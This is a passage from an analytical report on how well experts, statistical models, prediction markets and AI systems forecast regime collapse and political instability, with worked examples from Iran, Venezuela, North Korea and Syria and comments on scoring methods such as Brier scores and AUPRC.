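In the original society, the first person protests alone, because one person is 10% of the population and everyone else joins only if at least 20% are protesting. If the second person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, that person joins too. The protest then reaches 20%, which is enough for the third person to join, and so on up to the ninth. Only the last person, whose threshold is 100%, stays home.

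The average threshold is 47% in one society and 46% in the other, so even a poll that everyone answered honestly would barely tell them apart. Noticing that the second person had become more willing to protest wouldn't be enough to forecast the outcome either. In the third row that person changes in the same way, but the third person is slightly more cautious, and the protest stops at two people.

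The model also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterward. Once the regime has fallen, people air grievances they used to hide, and historians find many causes. In early 1990, a survey included a question, added at Kuran's request, asking East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it.

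Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising, because secret dissidents look just like contented citizens beforehand. That is not quite true, since some communist governments polled their citizens and kept the results secret. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers not to show it even to friends. But these polls measured what people wanted, while the cascade model depends on how many others would have to act before each person joined in, which many people may not know about themselves.

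Slee also doubts the model's assumption that protesters are safer in larger numbers. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, and the Chinese army opened fire in June 1989. This is the more serious objection. A model of protesters alone cannot predict whether soldiers will shoot, and the East European governments fell that autumn partly because most of them did not use their armies this way.

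The idea does extend to soldiers, though. A garrison that expects others to surrender has little reason to keep fighting, and each surrender makes the next more likely. That would explain why the governments in Kabul and Damascus fell so quickly, since soldiers rather than crowds made the decisive choices there. Neither version of the idea implies that every country is equally likely to collapse. Thresholds are hard to observe, so the date of a collapse is hard to predict, but poverty or a divided elite may still indicate which countries are at greater risk.

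### Collapses that did not come

Forecasters have also predicted many collapses that never happened. In June 1990 Nicholas Eberstadt, an American economist, published an article titled "The Coming Collapse of North Korea". Expectations of a collapse grew after Kim Il Sung died in 1994 and famine followed. In 1996 the commander of US forces in South Korea told Congress that the country would disintegrate and that only how and when were uncertain. The next year most members of a panel convened by the CIA doubted that the regime could last more than five years. The Kim family has since passed power to a third generation.

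Some of these forecasts may have helped prevent the collapse they predicted. China, South Korea and the United States sent North Korea food and fuel, partly because they feared what a collapse would bring. Being wrong because governments acted on the danger is a different kind of mistake from misreading the country.

Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies in 1991. The journalist Andres Oppenheimer published *Castro's Final Hour* in 1992, and a year later US intelligence agencies judged that Fidel Castro's government had a better than even chance of falling within a few years. Castro handed power to his brother in 2006 and died in 2016 with the Communist Party still in charge.

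China has attracted the most persistent predictions of collapse. In 1995 Jack Goldstone, whose team later published the instability model discussed earlier, expected a terminal crisis within 10 to 15 years. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the Communist Party would fall within about a decade. At the end of 2011 he pushed the date back a year. In 2015 the China scholar David Shambaugh wrote that the endgame of communist rule had begun but did not say when it would finish, so his forecast fails the clairvoyance test.

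*Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) argues that it is reasonable to check the records of theorists who enter high-stakes policy debates, because those records indicate how far to trust their next forecast. Chang's misses should make readers more skeptical of the next date he gives for the Chinese regime's collapse, but they don't show that the regime is safe. Similarly, the State Department's error on Iran doesn't show that every apparently stable autocracy is about to fall.

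### Why famous misses mislead

A hypothetical team of analysts covers 160 countries for ten years, or 1,600 country-years. Instability begins in 30 of those country-years, close to the 1.9% annual rate that Goldstone and colleagues found. The analysts issue 300 warnings.

| | Instability began | Nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts warned | 20 | 280 |
| Analysts did not warn | 10 | 1,290 |

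The analysts' warnings were useful, even though 280 of the 300 were wrong and the analysts missed a third of the 30 collapses. Instability followed 6.7% of the warnings, compared with 0.8% of the country-years without one, so the risk was nearly nine times as high after a warning. Someone who studied only the collapses or only the warnings would miss this difference.

The cases in this section have the same bias. Iran, the Soviet bloc, Egypt, Kabul and Damascus all come from the left-hand column, while North Korea, Cuba and China come from the top right and are included because they were memorable. Nobody holds an inquiry into the 1,290 quiet country-years. Someone who forecast every January from 1954 that the Shah would survive the year would have been right 25 times in a row, then missed his fall in 1979.

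The stronger complaint about the State Department's 1977 forecast is that it gave no probability. Nobody could tell whether the bureau meant a 60% chance of stability, which would have been a warning, or a 95% chance. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets avoid this problem by recording a number for every question, including routine ones.

### Venezuela and Iran, 2025–2026

Recent forecasts have often failed to distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. In November 2025, with American warships off Venezuela, President Donald Trump agreed in a television interview that Nicolás Maduro's days in power were numbered. American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president two days later with most of the government still in place. According to press reports, CIA analysts had correctly judged beforehand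 that loyalists like her were best placed to run the country if Maduro lost power. Under the definition Geddes and colleagues use, the handover changed the leader but not the regime.

Iran's government faced nationwide protests at the turn of the year, and its security forces killed thousands of people in January. On January 13, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the regime was in its last days or weeks. The New Republic's *Size, Fear, Anger, Repression, and More* argued that Iran might be closer to a revolutionary moment than at any time since 1979 but was not yet in a revolutionary transition, and warned against treating visible unrest as evidence of imminent collapse.

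On February 28 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within about ten days the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, named his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Eight weeks after Merz's forecast, the Islamic Republic was still choosing its leader through its own institutions.

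## How well do statistical models predict instability?

Statistical models give a risk estimate for every country in every year, so anyone can count their false alarms as well as their misses. The best known is the Political Instability Task Force model, which Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010 with CIA funding. They wanted to predict two years ahead which stable countries would become unstable.

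### Four variables and 117 onsets

Instability begins in only 1.9% of country-years, so a small random sample would contain almost none of it. Goldstone and colleagues instead borrowed a method from research on rare diseases, which compares patients with similar healthy people. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, out of 141, they randomly drew three stable countries from the same region and year as controls. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa fell into civil war in 1969, its controls were three countries in that region that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. They then compared all four countries as they were in 1967.

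They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a country's characteristics into a score:

ln(odds of instability) = regime type + infant mortality + neighbors at war + discrimination

Each term on the right has a weight estimated from the data. The odds are the probability that instability begins divided by the probability that it doesn't. Because the terms add on a logarithmic scale, each characteristic multiplies the odds by some factor.

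| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (could be chance) |
| Four or more neighbors with major armed conflict | Three or fewer | 22 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
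| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

Factionalism means winner-take-all competition between polarized blocs, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand before its 2006 coup. The estimate of 37 is rough, with a 95% range from 14 to 101.

Goldstone and colleagues also tried inflation, oil exports, ethnic diversity and many other variables that scholars had linked to conflict, but none improved the forecasts. Neural networks did hardly better than the simple regression. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder described a similar result from a 2012 contest between forecasting techniques in The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012). Most techniques gave much the same forecasts when their users had the same knowledge and data. They separated high-risk countries from low-risk ones, but none was very precise.

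The four-variable model sorted about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls correctly. It did better on adverse regime changes alone, at 88%. With data from four years before the onset instead of two, overall accuracy fell only to 75%.

### What a warning is worth

In the matched sample, instability followed in 87% of the cases that the model ranked in the riskiest tenth. No real country faced a risk that high. Onsets made up a quarter of the sample but only about 2% of real country-years, which inflates any probability read directly from the sample. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, had already criticized the task force's earlier models for giving probabilities that were too large and exaggerating their accuracy. They also called the task force's data the best in existence and said the errors were easy to correct. Goldstone and colleagues adjusted for the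 oversampling before ranking real countries.

Their most important test simulated the forecasts an analyst could have made with the model from 1994 on. The analyst estimates the weights from data up to that year, ranks the world's stable countries by their risk of instability in 1995 based on their condition in 1993, updates the weights with what happened, and repeats this through 2004. The table counts a country-year as flagged if it fell in the riskiest fifth.

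| | Instability began | No instability | Share with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

Goldstone and colleagues stress that the model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, or 86%. But someone deciding about one country needs to know how often a flag is right. Of the 251 country-years the model flagged, 233 passed without an onset, so reading a flag as a forecast of collapse would have been wrong about 13 times out of 14.

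The flag is still informative because it separates a 7% risk from a 0.3% risk. When a country is flagged, a precaution that would fully avert the harm is worth taking if its downsides are less than about 7% as large as that harm. A contingency plan for a flagged treaty partner would easily meet this condition, but refusing to sign a valuable treaty with that partner might not.

Raising the risk threshold for a warning makes warnings more reliable but misses more onsets. The riskiest tenth contained 14 of the 21 onsets in about 125 country-years, a risk of 11% a year. If that risk lasted, it would compound to 45% over five years and 70% over ten. Goldstone and colleagues' separate estimates for countries that enter the riskiest tenth are similar, at almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A country that probably won't become unstable this year may therefore still pose a serious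 risk to a long treaty.

The 0.3% annual rate for unflagged countries is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on only three events. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.06% and 0.9% a year, which would mean a 2% to 23% chance over 30 years.

The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Although the model's weights came only from past data, Goldstone and colleagues had chosen its four variables after studying instability onsets through 2003.

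### The model's accuracy did not last

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on other periods and found that it performed relatively poorly after 2004.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy makes a warning much less useful. If the model had flagged the same number of country-years in 1995–2004 but caught half of the onsets instead of 86%, the yearly risk would have been 4.2% for a flagged country and 1.1% for an unflagged one. Flagged countries would then have had four times the risk of unflagged ones, rather than 24 times.

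Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone do not explain the decline, even though they struck autocracies, which the model rates as the safest regimes. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, so weights that fit one period can mislead in another. The model's accuracy also varied a great deal between periods. It peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, so the 86% was a high point rather than a typical result.

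Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in a model of armed conflict whose designers had projected conflict as far as 2050. They also caution against treating good forecasts as proof of a causal theory. Goldstone and colleagues had done something close to this when they inferred from their results that political institutions matter more for stability than economic conditions do.

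A user of the model in 2005 would have had no reason to expect the drop, and at two onsets a year they would have needed several years to notice it. An AI treaty drafter who relies on a model's good record would be assuming that the causes of instability will stay the same for decades.

Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* that one of the four variables, the discrimination measure, has not been updated since 2009. They built a replacement model from regime type, infant mortality and years since the last instability, and tested it on years they had not used to build it. They suspect that many earlier models had too many variables for so few events and had partly fitted noise.

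Baillie and colleagues score their models by the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, and recall is the share of events the model warned of. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so false alarms lower it even when the data include thousands of easy cases where nothing happened. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which was 2% for the one-year model. That model scored 0.108, about five times better than guessing, but on average only about one warning in nine was right.

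### Coups and democratic decline

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast a narrower event, a leadership change that breaks a country's own rules, for example through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Their data contained 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. They built seven models on themes such as protest, inflation and unrest in neighboring countries. Each model estimates separately whether a country is at risk at all and, if it is, when the change will come. They combined the seven in a weighted average, but two models carried 97% of the weight.

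The results show how much a model's score depends on how researchers calculate it. In the test period, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.84 when the researchers scored it month by month and 0.96 when they grouped the same forecasts by year. It classified 99.2% of country-months correctly, but only eight of 3,772 contained an event, so always predicting "no event" would have been correct 99.8% of the time. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model caught about a quarter of events, and about half of its warnings came within six months of an event.

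Their forecasts for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10%, Egypt at 7% and Thailand at 6%. The Thai army seized power on May 22. The forecasters wrote that day in Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) that they had predicted the coup. The version of the forecast they had at the time ranked Thailand fourth, at 9%.

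A reader replied that a 9% chance of a coup also meant a 91% chance of no coup. Beger answered that 9% was about 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. Over six months, an average country had about a 1% chance of an irregular change, so the forecast was about nine times the base rate, or six times using the later figure. That is still a useful warning. The 20 highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so the forecasters should have expected roughly one irregular change among those countries. The Thai coup is consistent with that, but a single outcome is weak evidence that the probabilities were accurate.

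Only repeated forecasting can provide more evidence. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes how its authors kept issuing six-month forecasts and in 2015 published new ones every month, within two weeks of the start of each forecast period. Forecasters cannot adjust published predictions after seeing the outcome.

Democratic decline is easier to forecast. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, estimate the risk that a country will become more authoritarian within two years, as Hungary and Poland had. In V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, this means a drop on a four-step scale: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. The forecast combines three machine-learning models and more than 400 variables. In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, it had an AUROC of 0.85 and an AUPRC of 0.45,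 against a base rate of about 4%.

An AUPRC of 0.45 is far better than Baillie and colleagues' 0.108, but the forecasts are of different events. Decline is often gradual, and a country near the edge of a category needs only a small change to drop out of it. A country that slips from liberal to electoral democracy also still chooses its rulers by election, so many of the transitions that V-Dem forecasts would not end a regime in the sense that matters for a treaty. The share of countries undergoing these transitions also ranges from 1.4% in some years to 10% in others, which makes calibration hard to maintain.

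### Conflicts already under way

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of ten in 2024. However, wars tend to continue, so a list of last year's deadliest countries would also do well. For 2026, VIEWS projected the most deaths in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts. Iran was not in the projected top ten, but two months into the year American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader.

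PRIO also ran a competition in which teams from 13 institutions forecast conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 and stated how uncertain they were. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every entry, including several that used more elaborate methods, both for whole countries and for smaller areas. Conflictology essentially assumes that a place's coming months will resemble its recent past.

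Forecasting that past patterns will continue is least useful when a warning would matter most, which is before large-scale violence breaks out in a place that has seen little of it. The organizers concede in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) that single-number forecasts give users little information in such cases. The economists Mueller and Rauh call predicting these outbreaks the "hard problem", and they use the topics of newspaper articles to look for warning signs that do not appear in a country's conflict history.

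These models are also reliable only over short periods. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a newer method with VIEWS at forecasting local death counts, uses six-month forecasts and suggests that 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict reliably.

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95, the highest recent score, for a model trained on data from 2000 to 2023. Its data contain 662 "instability events" in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4%, which is about six times the rate at which new instability begins in the Task Force data. Either the study includes much smaller events or, more likely, many of its cases are countries where instability was already under way.

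Continuing instability is easy to predict, so a model can score well without predicting when instability begins. Suppose the 662 unstable country-years came from about 110 episodes that lasted six years each. Predicting that every country will stay as it was last year would give an AUROC of about 0.9 but miss all 110 onsets. Goldstone and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out countries with ongoing episodes.

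The 2026 study also covers 265 countries and territories, about 70 more than there are sovereign states. Including places that almost never have coups or wars raises the AUROC, as adding Norway did in the earlier example. An AUROC of 0.95 on these data therefore doesn't show that the model can predict the fall of a stable government better than the older models could.

### The great powers in the data

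Goldstone and colleagues' model places the United States and China in its two safest regime categories. They class China as a full autocracy and all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, as full democracies. China has 14 land neighbors, so it can meet the model's condition of having four neighbors at war, but the United States cannot because it has only two.

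The model's rating of the United States depends on a judgment about the country's politics. If the people who code regime types reclassified it as a partial democracy with factionalism, its odds of instability in the model would rise about 14-fold, even if nothing else had changed.

The model also predicts instability in general, while a treaty drafter needs to forecast regime change. Goldstone and colleagues record seven episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China in 1956, 1966 and 1988, France in 1958, Britain in 1971, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Russia in 1994. Only the French and Soviet episodes ended a regime. The Communist Party governed China through all three of its episodes, and Britain kept its constitution through the conflict in Northern Ireland.

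## How accurate are human and AI forecasters, and how far ahead?

Statistical models can use only what researchers have recorded for every country, but human forecasters can also consider a leader's health, a quarrel between generals or a rumor of peace talks. Since the 1980s, Philip Tetlock has been measuring how much that helps, at first with questions about the next few years.

### Experts over one to five years

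For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had given him more than 80,000 probability estimates. The main questions were about what would happen within one, three or five years. Many participants also answered questions outside their own field, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders.

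The experts in Tetlock's book did beat chance, and Tetlock and colleagues call its best-known summary, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", an exaggeration. But specialists struggled to do better than outsiders, and the experts had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past frequencies would continue, including on questions about leader turnover. Accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, and how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

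A treaty drafter who asks a country specialist whether a leader will still be in power in five years may therefore learn little beyond the base rate.

### What selection, training and averaging add

Researchers later tested whether better methods could improve on this. In 2010 the US government funded a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which teams looked for the best ways to collect and combine probability judgments about world events (described briefly in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026). Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Most questions closed within months, and few stayed open for much more than a year.

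Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training forecasters improved accuracy by 8% to 12%, and that selecting the best performers, whom the project called superforecasters, improved it by 25% to 40%. They note that both figures come from short-range forecasts.

Averaging several people's forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. For any question, whatever the outcome,

average Brier score of the individuals = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

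Suppose one person gives a coup a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If the coup happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.13, while the average forecast has 0.09. The average forecast's error is lower by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. The average won't always beat the better forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

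When forecasters hold different evidence, a simple average of their forecasts is too close to 50%. If two forecasters both start at 50% and each moves to 70% on evidence the other lacks, the combined evidence justifies about 84%. Researchers therefore often move the average further from 50%, but this makes the forecast overconfident if the forecasters all have the same evidence.

### A test that took 25 years

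Long-range forecasts are rarely scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, notes that past ones are often too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check a precise one may be missing when it comes due.

One exception is a side project in which Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues could score the last of these in 2022. Both groups predicted which states would become declared nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock counted people as experts if a good part of their career had concerned the topic or, in 1997, if they had written about it. By this definition, 15 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

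The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score from assigning every case a probability equal to the event's actual frequency, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Topic | Horizon | Share of cases that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
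| | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all horizons, the nuclear experts scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057, where lower is better. Both groups were well calibrated, and almost all of the gap came from resolution, where the experts scored twice as high. In 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a state declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

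On the border questions, experts did no better than non-experts, scoring 0.097 to the non-experts' 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. As the forecasts reached further ahead, error grew 2.5 times as fast as it did on the nuclear questions. At 25 years, both groups were only slightly better than the base rate.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, reports the same pattern in AUROC scores. The nuclear experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while scores on border changes fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

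One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, proposed as an explanation that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for a specialist to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a bomb takes a known series of technical steps, which a specialist can watch for. Borders change for many reasons that differ from case to case.

Regime change looks more like border change in this respect. It can come from a coup, an invasion, an uprising or a leader's death, and no specialist has a checklist that covers them all. Treisman did offer one reason for hope. In his research on how economic development affects democratization, he found long-range forecasting easier than short-range. A forecast that a country is likely to democratize eventually doesn't include the year, but the year matters less for a treaty meant to last for decades.

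### Where the long-range forecasts went wrong

The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Their 25-year forecasts were about 6 percentage points too high on average, and the experts' were about 4 points too high. The largest false alarm was Iran, which experts gave a 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, more than non-experts did. Tetlock and colleagues say that if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran, expertise would have had almost no value.

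They underestimated the chance of border change by about 2 points on average over all horizons. When experts gave a border less than a 50% chance of changing, it changed 9% of the time. On the nuclear questions, events that experts gave less than a 50% chance happened 2% of the time.

Part of the problem was the coarse answer scale, which left 65% of the answers at zero. The instructions told people to round a probability down to zero if it seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so someone who put the five-year risk at 4% had to record it as zero.

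The forecasts also rose too slowly over longer periods. If the annual risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose more slowly than this, although the nuclear experts came closest. Tetlock and colleagues suspect anchoring, or staying too close to one's first number. They acknowledge that the real risk may not have been constant, but doubt that this explains the forecasts for 1997 to 2022.

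A third possibility is that forecasters didn't know whether a country was stable or fragile, as in the earlier example, which would make some of this caution reasonable. A forecaster in that position should raise the estimate more slowly than the formula does as the horizon lengthens. Steeper forecasts would have made the nuclear results worse, since the 25-year forecasts were already too high, but they would probably have improved the border results.

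### What skeptics and optimists make of it

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude, and people had to answer quickly, at about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving events to give forecasters a chance of success. They concede that whatever long-range skill they found was partly due to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

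Skeptics of long-range forecasting can argue that the nuclear experts were lucky and that their assumptions happened to fit that quarter century. More than half the answers were about borders, where expertise did not improve accuracy. The nuclear result also depends on only three new nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other in 1998, so the three cases are not fully independent.

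Optimists can reply that the experts kept their lead when the researchers counted only the hard cases. They also kept it when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and again as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had too. People who forecast this well in an hour might do better with more time, training and a finer scale for their forecasts.

Both sides have a point, but the optimists have shown only that long-range skill is possible on some topics. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the error curves and projected that border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50% for events about 50 years away, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still be better for events a century away. Beating 50% is a weak test for rare events, since always saying "never" also beats it.

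The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave it an average probability of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-experts gave it 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score (lower is better) would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-experts. A single rare disaster can therefore reverse the ranking of forecasters, which matters for AI treaties because they are meant to guard against rare disasters.

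More recent evidence also suggests that expertise rarely gives forecasters a general advantage. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

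### Regime survival on forecasting platforms, 2024–2026

Anyone can now look up a probability that a government will fall. Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers and combines them. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a 5% chance.

Before rebels took Aleppo in November 2024, the Polymarket price of Bashar al-Assad losing power by the end of the year was 3.5 cents on the dollar. On November 29, with most of the city lost, it was 4.8 cents, and the next day it jumped to 34 (Wolinsky, *Betting on Assad's Fall*, an investor's account of his own winning bet). When a Metaculus question on Assad closed on December 6, two days before he fled, its 29 forecasters still gave him a 70% chance of lasting until the end of the year (Metaculus, *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on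 December 31, 2024?*, 2024).

The early price implied more risk than it appears to. A 3.5% chance in about five weeks is equivalent to roughly 30% a year, more than twice the failure rate that Geddes and colleagues found for military dictatorships. Traders, like governments, underestimated the speed of the collapse.

Forecasters missed both when and how Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. In 2018, devong.tucker (2018) asked Metaculus users when he would leave office, and their combined estimate was May 2021. He stayed in power until American forces seized him on January 3, 2026. Just before that, Kalshi traders put the chance of his leaving before February at about 13% (Axios, *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the equivalent Polymarket odds had been as low as 5.5%, and that an account less than a week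 old made more than $400,000 from the capture, which raised suspicions of insider trading.

Forecasters did better on Maduro's successor, Delcy Rodríguez. The crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 98% chance that she would still be in office on April 30, and she was. But that was the final forecast, taken just before the question closed, when little time remained for her to lose office.

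Traders overestimated the risk of regime collapse in Iran. After the killing of Ali Khamenei, Polymarket's price for the regime falling by June 30 reached 41 cents (404 Media, *Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom*). By June it was 1 cent, according to *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* on Orrery, a site that tracks these markets. In August, Orrery listed a new contract with a September deadline at 2 cents.

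Some of the Iranian contracts also failed the clairvoyance test. Reuters (2026) reported that traders had bet $150 million on two contracts about Khamenei's removal, and that both were in dispute after his death. The problem would be worse for a contract on whether a state had "left" an AI treaty, since the argument over North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty has lasted more than 20 years.

These few cases cannot show whether the platforms are calibrated, and journalists write about long shots mainly when they pay off. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, offers a broader check, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted the equation

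log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

A slope b of 1, with a near zero, means the prices are calibrated. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, so contracts on unlikely events are overpriced. For political contracts on Kalshi more than a month from closing, b was 1.73. Ignoring a, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 2%, and 41 cents to about 35%. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

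A drafter who treated a 10% market price for a regime's fall as its probability could therefore overstate the risk several times over. The correction is uncertain for regime collapse, because the political contracts Le studied are mostly about elections and government policy.

### Whether an event will happen, and when

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) tested how much warning Polymarket gives of unscheduled events. They found 208 that had happened, such as military strikes, ceasefires and talks, and dated each by the first web report. They excluded elections and domestic politics, so the study does not test forecasts of regime survival.

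A day before the first report, 56% of the events that had a contract trading were priced at 50 cents or more. A week before, the share was 43%. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew in advance, the share was 100% a day before and 98% a week before. Military strikes were among the hardest events to foresee, with a median price of 32 cents the day before.

Polymarket advertises an accuracy of about 90% a month ahead, but 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets ended in "no", so a trader who always bet on "no" would be right about three-quarters of the time. A high share of correct answers can hide the failures that matter, as it did in the State Department's record on the Shah.

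Fan and colleagues then separated what the prices implied about whether an event would happen from what they implied about when. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. A week before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but that if one came, there was only about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) it would happen by the end of February. By the day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents.

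Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about one-eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would happen. A few large accounts made money from timing, but adding their purchases to the current price did not improve forecasts of whether an event would come within days.

We would expect this from Kuran's model of revolutions. It is mildly encouraging for treaty drafters, because the chance that a partner's regime falls in the next ten years matters more to them than the month it falls. But traders in these markets usually forecast whether something will happen within weeks or months, and nobody has shown that they are as good at this over a decade.

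### AI forecasters

The main test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others from data on armed conflict, the economy, financial markets and Wikipedia. AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet, and the institute compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters.

In October 2025, superforecasters led the best AI system by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That gap was about a year of AI progress at the rate the institute had measured, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. Its later report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically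 level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

AI results on Metaculus looked less impressive. As of May 2026, AI models were approaching the accuracy of ordinary users' combined forecast but were far behind the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That comparison included only off-the-shelf models, without the kind of search and averaging that Cassi adds.

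Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the new ones. The institute says this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for fall 2026.

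On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 entrants as of August 11. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none was clearly better after allowing for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI and the best humans may therefore be level on these questions partly because both stay near the market price.

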